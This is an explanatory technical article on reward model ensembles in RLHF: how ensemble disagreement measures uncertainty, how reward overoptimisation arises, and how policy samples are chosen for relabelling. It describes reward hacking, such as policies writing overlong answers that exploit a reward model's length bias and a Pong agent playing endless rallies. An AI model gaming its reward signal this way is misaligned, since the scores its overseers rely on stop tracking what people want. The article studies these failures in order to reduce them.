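# Using Reward Model Ensembles to Choose Policy Samples for Relabelling in RLHF

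## RLHF and why a fixed reward model becomes unreliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write responses that people prefer, in tasks where nobody can write down a rule for what makes a response good. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers now use it as one of several training stages after the initial training on text, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

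A reward model's score estimates how people would judge a response, and it is most accurate on responses like the ones they compared. Training moves the language model away from those responses. One remedy is to train several reward models, find the responses on which their scores differ most, have a person or a stronger AI model judge them, and retrain the reward models on the new judgements. Whether this can work depends on why the reward model fails.

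### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good responses that people wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers rank between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model is trained on these pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly. A prompt together with a response that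 the policy generates for it during training is called a policy sample, or rollout.

The reward model is itself a language model whose final layer outputs a number instead of a word. To learn from comparisons it needs a link between numbers and choices, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies one. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

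P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses score 3 and 2, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 would also give about 0.73. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and two reward models whose scores differ by the same constant on every response make identical predictions.

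Training minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's.

Reinforcement learning could now simply maximise r. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

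R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the supervised model from which it started, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. For a given prompt it is

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

summed over all possible responses y. It equals zero when both models assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when the policy often writes things that the supervised model would almost never have written. Nobody can sum over all responses, so training code estimates the divergence from the responses that the policy actually generates. One that has become four times as probable as it was under the supervised model contributes log 4, or about 1.39, and with β set to 0.1 it loses 0.14 of its score. This penalty was still the most popular control of its kind in 2026, according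 to Lambert's textbook.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty is used partly to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on.

### Why the scores go wrong

A reward model learns whatever patterns separate the better response from the worse one in its training pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If the longer answer is always the better one in the training pairs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct for those pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy's answers longer than any in the training pairs, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies give very long answers where a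 short one would have been better. Stiennon and colleagues measured this kind of bias directly. They had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the edited versions. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

A reward model scores some unfamiliar responses too high and others too low, and reinforcement learning favours the ones it scores too high. An error that affects one response in ten thousand at the start of training can become common by the end, because training rewards the policy for producing those responses.

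Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the problem as distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Let θ° be the reward model parameters that best fit human preferences on the supervised model's responses, and θ* the parameters that best fit them on the current policy's responses. θ° can never have a lower loss than θ* on the current policy's responses, and the two losses are certain to match only before the first update. The argument reasonably assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Even an unlimited supply of preference pairs from the supervised model would therefore not close the gap. Closing it requires either preference data on the policy's own responses or, as the paper proposes, reweighting the old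 pairs so that they resemble those responses.

### Overoptimisation

The result is usually called overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Lambert's textbook distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at raising the score, but the score no longer tracks what people want.

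Gao and colleagues made the measurement that most later work starts from. Tracing the whole curve with human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, play the part of human preference. It labelled 100,000 pairs, of which they held back a tenth for testing. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The gold model's scores showed what the policies had really gained. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

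G(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they fade. The curve rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

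Training with the KL penalty did not improve policies' gold scores at any given distance from the initial policy. Its effect resembled early stopping, though the authors warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The penalty limits how far the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable, but it does not change the reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall with human labellers, who might have behaved differently from a gold reward model. They trained a range of summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased further, labellers liked them less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with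 human preference.

How much would more preference data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, picking or reweighting sampled responses by score instead of running reinforcement learning. The formula fitted closely, and a plain log M fitted nearly as well. Growth is slow on either reading: between 600 comparisons and 300,000, a 500-fold increase, √(log M) rises by only about 40%. The theory behind the formula does assume that whoever collects the comparisons picks them without any information about the rewards. Choosing them by the disagreement of reward models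 breaks that assumption on purpose, and the authors leave adaptive collection of this kind to future work.

There is also a theoretical case for refreshing the reward model as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues imagine splitting the distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

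which exceeds the single-round gain by b · d · log k. They did not test those assumptions. The practice itself was familiar: Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the labelling and reinforcement learning steps indefinitely, with comparisons from the latest policy. Most of their own comparisons nonetheless came from supervised models, and only some from policies that had been through reinforcement learning.

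### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

Each refresh needs new labels, so it matters which responses get them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more labels reduce it. For example, if no answer in the preference pairs is longer than 300 words and the policy writes one of 900, the reward model has little basis for scoring it. Labelling some long answers would provide that basis. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by people's differing preferences, remains even with more data. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When careful people want different things from a response, more labels help estimate how opinion divides, but they don't make it possible to predict what the next person will choose.

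*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways of measuring reward model uncertainty, gives the standard decomposition. Let Y be 1 if a labeller prefers response A to response B, and 0 otherwise. Let θ range over the reward models that the data leave plausible. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the variance between the models' predictions, and the aleatoric part is the average of the label variances that the models predict.

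If three reward models each predict a 50% chance that A wins, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and all of it is aleatoric because the predictions do not differ. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90% for another pair of responses, the average and total variance are the same, but about 0.11 of the variance now comes from differences between the models' predictions. A new label is worth more on this second pair. The two pairs would be indistinguishable with a single reward model that predicted 50% for both. This is the basic argument for training a set of reward models, called an ensemble, and recording their disagreement (the spread of their outputs on the same input).

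Most work on reward models treats the underlying score as fixed but unknown and places all the aleatoric uncertainty in the label, through the Bradley–Terry probability. Under that convention, any spread in the ensemble members' scores counts as epistemic uncertainty. Some methods instead treat the reward itself as noisy, which changes the equation.

### Two meanings of relabelling

Relabelling a policy sample can mean getting a new judgement, from a person or a stronger AI model, of a sample that only the reward models had scored. In simulated robotics, the word often means recomputing stored rewards. The control policy there learns from stored experience, and each stored step carries the reward that the reward model gave it at the time. These rewards go out of date because the reward model changes during training, as *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, points out.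 *PEBBLE* (2021) recomputes them with the updated reward model and calls this relabelling. This improved performance significantly on a simulated four-legged walking task. But recomputing adds no new judgement, so if the current reward model is wrong about some behaviour, the error spreads to the old data as well, and only a new judgement can correct it. *PEBBLE* also tries using disagreement between reward models to choose which comparisons to request from its teacher, but does not call that relabelling.

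Choosing questions by a reward model's uncertainty predates RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built on work by Wilson and colleagues (2012) and Daniel and colleagues (2014), and measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The ensemble had three reward predictors, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons gathered so far. To pick the next questions, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had every predictor estimate which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the estimates varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

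Their evidence on when to collect comparisons was clearer. They normally collected them throughout training. When they did so only at the beginning, the reward predictors captured just part of the true reward and the agents behaved oddly. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A language model's overlong answers arise in the same way, when the reward model encourages behaviour that its training data did not cover.

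Researchers have since used ensemble disagreement in two ways, which *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares. Some subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards while the policy trains, and others use disagreement to select comparisons for labelling. The penalty steers the policy away from responses that the reward models cannot score reliably, even good ones. New labels are meant to make the scores for such responses reliable.

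*Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines selection, relabelling and retraining in one method for language models, UGDA (Uncertainty-Gradient based Data Augmentation). UGDA first trains several reward models on the same preference pairs. It then trains the policy on their average score and stores every policy sample with the variance of its scores. It keeps the half of the samples with the highest variance, then the half of those with the highest influence score. The influence score uses gradients to estimate how much training on a sample would reduce the loss on a validation set. GPT-4 or human labellers rate the selected samples from 1 to 5. UGDA converts these ratings to each reward model's scale, trains the reward models on the converted ratings, and then trains the policy again with the refined reward models.

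## Building the ensemble and measuring its disagreement

UGDA's reward models all learn from the same preference pairs. If they also started from the same weights and were trained on the pairs in the same order, they would be identical, and the variance of their scores would be zero on every response. An ensemble therefore needs some source of difference between its members. Ideally, the members agree where the training pairs make clear how to score a response and disagree elsewhere. The designs in use differ mainly in how much of the network the members share, which also determines how much compute and memory the ensemble needs.

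### Ways to make the members differ

The simplest design is to train several complete reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training pairs. They trained each model on all the data because models trained on less do worse. The random resamples that Christiano and colleagues used add variety, but a resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the original comparisons.

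*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives parameter counts for this design and two smaller ones. M is the number of parameters in the transformer (the body of the language model), L is the number in the linear layer that turns its output into a score, and A is the number in a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The last column below assumes a transformer with 7 billion parameters and adapters of at most 1% of that size.

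| Design | What each member has to itself | Parameters for k members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Everything | k(M + L) | 21 billion |
| Linear heads | Output layer | M + kL | 7 billion |
| LoRA adapters | Adapter and output layer | M + kL + kA | At most 7.2 billion |

Three separate reward models take up 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the policy and the supervised model must also fit in memory during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore could not run separate ensemble members at that stage. Groups with smaller models or more hardware do run them. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward models of 2 billion parameters each.

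Linear heads take the least compute because all members share one transformer. Training takes about as much compute as for a single reward model, and one forward pass gives every member's score. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) gets twenty rewards per pass this way from a 1-billion-parameter model. However, every head uses the same features. If the transformer represents two very different responses in nearly the same way, every head will give them similar scores, and the heads will tend to agree with one another about both.

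LoRA adapters let each member change the computation inside the transformer. Instead of a full update to a d × d weight matrix W, a member learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and uses W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, this takes about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. The saving is mostly in memory. Scoring a response with k members takes k passes because each member's computation differs, and training an adapter still requires running the whole frozen model forwards and backwards.

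Training only the adapters did not work well for Zhang and colleagues, whose transformer had never learned to predict rewards. So they first trained the whole transformer with several linear heads on one preference dataset, then froze it and trained the adapters on another. With three members, policies trained against the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 4.20 for linear heads. The margins of error were 0.12 and 0.10, so the gap is weak evidence that adapters are better.

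A second difficulty is that LoRA members are too similar. Training starts with B at zero, so every member begins with the same transformer and learns only a small change to it. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a plain LoRA ensemble measured uncertainty poorly, and they suspected lack of diversity. They stack the members' A matrices and add a term to the training loss that favours a high rank in the stack. A stack of three rank-16 adapters has rank 16 if they are identical and 48 if they are fully independent. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so they use the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) divided by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If all singular values within an adapter are equal, this ratio is √16 = 4 for three identical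 adapters and √48 ≈ 6.9 for three that share no directions.

The term makes the members' weights differ, but this does not guarantee that their scores differ in the right places. The main loss also applies to the members' average score, not to each member separately, so two members can disagree about a training pair without penalty as long as the average ranks it correctly.

The largest ensemble among these designs has 100 members and needs few extra parameters. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attach small networks to a reward model with about 9 billion parameters. One head, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, gives the ordinary reward estimate. Each of the 100 members then consists of two networks whose outputs are added together:

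- a prior network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, which starts with random weights and never changes
- a trainable network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which learns from the preference pairs.

Each prior network adds a fixed random score to every response. Where there is training data, the trainable network learns to cancel that score, because the sum of the two has to fit the labels. Elsewhere, nothing forces it to do so, and the 100 members disagree because their priors differ. Different seeds also give the members different initial weights, but training can erase that difference, whereas the prior network remains in the sum permanently.

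These additions increase the parameter count by well under 5%. Training takes little extra compute because only the ordinary head's updates reach the transformer. The transformer is frozen while the 100 trainable networks are trained, so its output for each response needs computing only once. As with linear heads, the weakness is that every member depends on the same features. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

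### Calculating the spread

Once the members exist, the mean and variance of their scores for a response y to a prompt x are

r̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σ rᵢ(x, y)

v(x, y) = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))².

If three members score a response 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1, the mean is 1.47, the variance is 0.20 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.45. Some papers divide by k − 1 instead of k, which gives a variance of 0.30 here. This doesn't change how responses rank, because it multiplies every response's variance by the same factor.

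The number of members matters more. If the scores of k members were independent draws from a normal distribution, the typical error in the estimated variance would be √(2/(k − 1)) times the true variance. That is 100% for three members, 47% for ten and 14% for a hundred. Sun and colleagues use three LoRA members in UGDA, so their variance estimate for any one response is rough. Keeping the upper half of a large set tolerates some of this noise, but many responses near the middle will be wrongly kept or dropped.

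UGDA calculates its variance from the rewards after subtracting the KL penalty, which might seem to mix distance from the supervised model into the measure of uncertainty. It does not. Member i's penalised reward is

Rᵢ(x, y) = rᵢ(x, y) − β · D,

where D is the KL term. D depends only on the policy and the supervised model, so D and β are the same for every member. The mean penalised reward is then r̄ − β · D, and

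Rᵢ − R̄ = (rᵢ − β · D) − (r̄ − β · D) = rᵢ − r̄.

Subtracting the same penalty from each score lowers the mean but doesn't change the variance. With a penalty of 0.14, the three scores above become 0.96, 1.06 and 1.96. Their mean falls to 1.33 and their variance is still 0.20. A response far from anything the supervised model would write therefore gets a high variance only if the ensemble members disagree about it.

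### The offset problem

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. Nothing in the training data makes these constants the same across ensemble members.

Suppose one member scores a pair of responses 1.0 and 0.2, and another scores them 4.0 and 3.2. Both put the first response ahead by 0.8, so both predict that 69% of people would prefer it. They agree on everything they could learn from the training data, yet their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 1.5. On a second pair, the members give scores of (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 1.4). They now disagree about which response is better, predicting that 69% and 35% of people would prefer the first, but the standard deviations for the two responses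 are only 0.1 and 0.6. A method that ranks responses by the spread of raw scores would send the first pair for relabelling ahead of the second.

If each member's offset were the same for every prompt, it would do less harm but still distort the ranking. For example, if the second of two members scores each response 3 + δ points above the first, where 3 comes from their offsets and δ is their real disagreement on that response, the standard deviation of their scores is |3 + δ| / 2. This is 1.5 when they agree (δ = 0), 1.75 when δ is 0.5, and 1.25 when δ is −0.5. A response on which the members disagree can therefore rank below one on which they agree.

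One remedy is to centre the rewards during training. *RewardUQ* adds a term to each member's loss, proportional to

(r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²,

averaged over the training pairs. This pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. The members in the first example would move towards scores of 0.4 and −0.4, and the false disagreement would disappear. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked. Its own search over settings nevertheless turned the term off in three of the ten configurations with small neural network heads, so it does not always matter in practice. The term also acts only on training prompts, and whether the offsets stay small on new prompts depends on how well the members generalise.

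Another remedy is to measure the spread on quantities that have no offset, such as the margin, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), or the predicted preference probability. Asghari and colleagues use the variance of the probability. The two measures can rank pairs differently. If two members give margins of 5 and 8, the standard deviation of the margins is 1.5, but both members predict a probability above 99%, so a label would add little information. Margins of −1.5 and 1.5 have the same standard deviation, but the predicted probabilities are 18% and 82%. The variance of the probability ranks the second pair much higher, which is sensible when the next step is to ask which response is better.

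Both measures need two responses to the same prompt, but a policy sample has only one. The supervised model could supply a second. Some reinforcement learning methods already generate several responses per prompt, and subtracting each member's average score over those responses removes its offset for that prompt. UGDA, as Sun and colleagues describe it, does neither and uses the variance of the raw scores. They observe that their members' scores follow different distributions, but they correct for this only later, when converting new ratings into rewards, and not when selecting samples. Some of the variance used to rank samples may therefore come from offsets.

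### Comparing methods of measuring uncertainty

Most papers choose one way of estimating uncertainty and go straight on to reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell whether the estimates were any good. RewardUQ tests the estimates themselves. It compares four methods, each of which gives a reward r and an uncertainty u for every response:

- **Small heads.** Twenty small neural networks, each with two layers of 128 units, read the output of a frozen language model. A penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights to preserve variety.
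- **LoRA adapters.** Eight adapters of rank 16 each have their own linear head.
- **Dropout.** This method trains a language model directly on the preference pairs and reads off a reward from how much more probable a response has become. Randomly switching off parts of the model's final layer in twenty different ways gives twenty rewards.
- **A Bayesian linear head.** A single linear head reads the output of a frozen language model, and a formula gives its uncertainty.

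For the last method, let z be the vector by which the language model represents a prompt and response. The reward is θᵀz, where θ holds the weights of the head, and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, and λ is a small constant multiplying the identity matrix I. The uncertainty u is high when z points in a direction along which the two responses in a training pair rarely differed. This method needs only one model, but the offset problem returns in another form. Features that come from the prompt are the same for both responses and cancel in H, so an unusual prompt can raise u even if the head compares responses to it well.

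The language models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. A second set, Skywork-Reward-V2, consists of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA and dropout needed more computation, so the comparison includes them only up to 4 billion parameters. Settings were chosen on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 training pairs, and the training was repeated on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. Every model was tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs with known preferences.

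For each response, the method gives an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a scaling factor unrelated to the KL penalty. It is 2 for the small heads and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The offset problem would make this test unreliable. For the two members that scored a pair (1.0, 0.2) and (4.0, 3.2), the intervals overlap almost entirely, and the bounds on the preference probability run from below 0.1% to above 99.9%, although both members predict 69%.

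The ranking score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones. With w for the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT for the share that it ranks correctly and confidently, and CF for the share that it ranks wrongly and confidently, the score is

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw).

The constant α, set to 0.2, controls how much plain accuracy counts. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and is confident and correct on 50% of all pairs and confident and wrong on 5%. Its score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or about 0.46. A model that is never confident scores zero.

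The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads when the training data was UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork model than from plain Qwen3. From plain Qwen3, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adjust the language model's own features. Starting from a tuned model raised both accuracy and the share of correct predictions that were confident. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

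The paper also measures calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model predicts 70% for a group of pairs, people should have preferred the first response in about 70% of them. For the 0.6-billion and 4-billion Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap was below 0.1 for every method. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and its confident ones were slightly too confident. The paper separately measures whether the true frequencies stay inside the predicted bounds. This error was typically below 0.04 but rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Because this measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow, a method could do well by always giving very wide ones, but the ranking score guards against this.

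When building an ensemble, it helps to start from an existing reward model where possible, because small heads or a Bayesian head can then match LoRA adapters with far less compute. UGDA's reward models start from a supervised model instead, and adapters have the advantage in that case. The comparison deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. UGDA needs its variance to be informative on samples from a policy trained to raise the same reward model's score, and RewardBench pairs do not come from such a policy.

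### Uncertainty from a single model

Another approach that needs no ensemble, like dropout and the Bayesian head, is to have the reward model predict its own uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, give the model two outputs for each quality, such as helpfulness or coherence: a mean and a standard deviation. They argue that when training draws rewards at random from the predicted distribution, the Bradley–Terry loss cannot teach the model the standard deviation, because the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero. Their derivation overlooks that the random draw also changes the reward inside the loss. Since the loss is a convex function of the reward, extra noise always raises it on average, so training would drive the predicted standard deviation towards zero. Their conclusion that this loss cannot teach the model its uncertainty still holds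 in practice, and they train on numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

A predicted standard deviation of this kind is meant to capture how much ratings vary, which is aleatoric uncertainty. To measure epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three such models and take the largest gap between their scores. For the scores 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1, that gap is 1.0. They tested both measures on arithmetic problems, as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, and both were higher than usual. Discarding the most uncertain responses also made the remaining predictions more accurate. In practice, then, the predicted standard deviation also reflects epistemic uncertainty, because a model trained to predict the spread of ratings predicts wide spreads on material it handles badly.

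The newest of these methods, from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026), trains one model to predict quantiles, the levels below which given shares of the ratings should fall. At the 90% level, for example, a guess 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and a guess 1 point too high adds 0.1, so the loss is lowest when nine in ten ratings fall below the guess. The median serves as the reward, and the width of an interval around the densest ratings serves as the uncertainty. The interval widths are set using a held-out fifth of the training data, so that the intervals contain the true rating at least 90% of the time.

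They tested each method's predictions on the half of the test responses where its uncertainty was lowest. On the HelpSteer dataset, the quantile method explained 54% of the variance in ratings, compared with 40% for an ensemble and 37% for dropout. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 79%, 63% and 61%. Because each method was scored on a different half and with its own predictions, the results don't separate the quality of the rewards from the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

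The quantile method has two disadvantages for choosing what to relabel. Its intervals are wide wherever ratings vary, including where people want different things and another label would not help. The intervals also rely on calibration data from the training distribution. Pan and colleagues did not test the method in reinforcement learning, but they warn that severe distribution shift during policy training may make the intervals unreliable.

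### Lowering the reward where members disagree

Researchers more often use disagreement to discourage the policy from producing responses that cause it. This needs no new labels, only a different way of combining the members' scores. In the first systematic study with language models, Coste and colleagues compared the plain mean with two more cautious objectives, worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO). Zhang and colleagues tried a third, the lower confidence bound (LCB). These objectives give the following rewards for the scores 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1.

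| Objective | Reward given to the policy | Result for 1.1, 1.2, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ | 1.47 |
| WCO | Lowest rᵢ | 1.10 |
| LCB | r̄ − β · standard deviation | 1.02 with β = 1 |
| UWO | r̄ − λ · variance | 1.37 with λ = 0.5 |

If one member scores a bad response far too high, the mean score rises too, and the policy can exploit the mistake. Under worst-case optimization (WCO), which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, one member that does not overrate the response is enough to prevent this. However, WCO can fail when one member's scores are offset from the others'. If the offset is 3 points downward, for example, that member nearly always gives the lowest score, and the ensemble behaves like a single reward model.

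Coste and colleagues trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In half of their experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% in final gold score, and by about 75% with noisy labels. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did when the labels were noisy.

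In reinforcement learning, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which lowered the policy's gold score. The gains also held for larger reward models and more training data.

Zhai and colleagues point out that the KL penalty can raise the reward of a poor response. If the policy generates a poor response that has become half as likely as it was under the supervised model, its KL term is negative, and with β = 0.1 the response gains 0.07. The problem is worse if the reward model also overrates the response. They therefore subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores, measured relative to its average over all earlier samples, so that only responses with more disagreement than usual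 lose reward.

It is less clear how much the caution adds beyond averaging. Zhang and colleagues found that LCB performed about as well as the plain mean. They used three members and judged the results by GPT-4's preferences. A member with an unusually high score also raises both the mean and the variance, so the correction depends on the error it should correct. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* avoids this by taking the reward from one head and calculating the variance from the other nineteen.

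Sun and colleagues use LCB and UWO as baselines for UGDA, but UGDA trains its first policy on the plain mean. Only the KL penalty then discourages that policy from producing responses on which the members disagree. This leaves the policy open to overoptimisation, but it also adds more of the responses that UGDA is designed to find to the stored samples.

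## Which reward errors disagreement reveals and which it misses

UGDA treats high variance among the reward scores from its three ensemble members as a sign that a policy sample's reward may be wrong. This can catch a mistake that only one or two members make. But if all three overrate a response by the same amount, the variance is zero and the mean reward is too high by that amount. How useful disagreement is for choosing what to relabel therefore depends on how much of the members' error is shared, with all of them wrong in the same direction.

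### Splitting each member's error in two

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out this dependence. Let q be the true quality of a response and e_j the error in member j's score, so that the score is q + e_j. In the simplest case, each error has two parts:

e_j = c + u_j.

Each member's error is the sum of a shared error c and an individual error u_j. The shared error may arise because all members learned from preference pairs in which longer answers tended to win, while u_j may come from member j's random seed. Averaging the members' scores shrinks the individual errors but leaves c intact. Subtracting the mean score from a member's score cancels c and leaves u_j minus the average of the u_j, so disagreement depends only on the individual errors.

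To put numbers on this, suppose that every member's error averages zero over the responses to a prompt and has variance s². Let J be the number of members and ρ the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(mean's error) = [J · s² + J(J − 1) · ρs²] / J² = s² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The expected disagreement follows from a fact about any set of numbers: the average of their squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. The members' squared errors average s², so

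expected disagreement = s² − Var(mean's error) = s² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

Disagreement here is the variance of the ensemble members' scores. Offsets that differ between members would add to this variance, so the formula applies only to scores without such offsets.

The two quantities therefore add up to s² for members of a given accuracy. The table gives their values for five members with s² = 1. Its last column, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent members whose mean would be as accurate as the ensemble's.

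| Average correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

When ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, disagreement falls by three quarters even though the variance of the mean's error more than doubles. Adding members barely helps when ρ = 0.8, because the variance cannot fall below ρs². Even an unlimited number would only reduce it from 0.84s² to 0.80s².

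Disagreement can also be low because every member is accurate. An ensemble of five members with s² = 0.25 and ρ = 0.2 has an expected disagreement of 0.16, the same as one with s² = 1 and ρ = 0.8. The variance of the mean's error is 0.09 for the first ensemble and 0.84 for the second.

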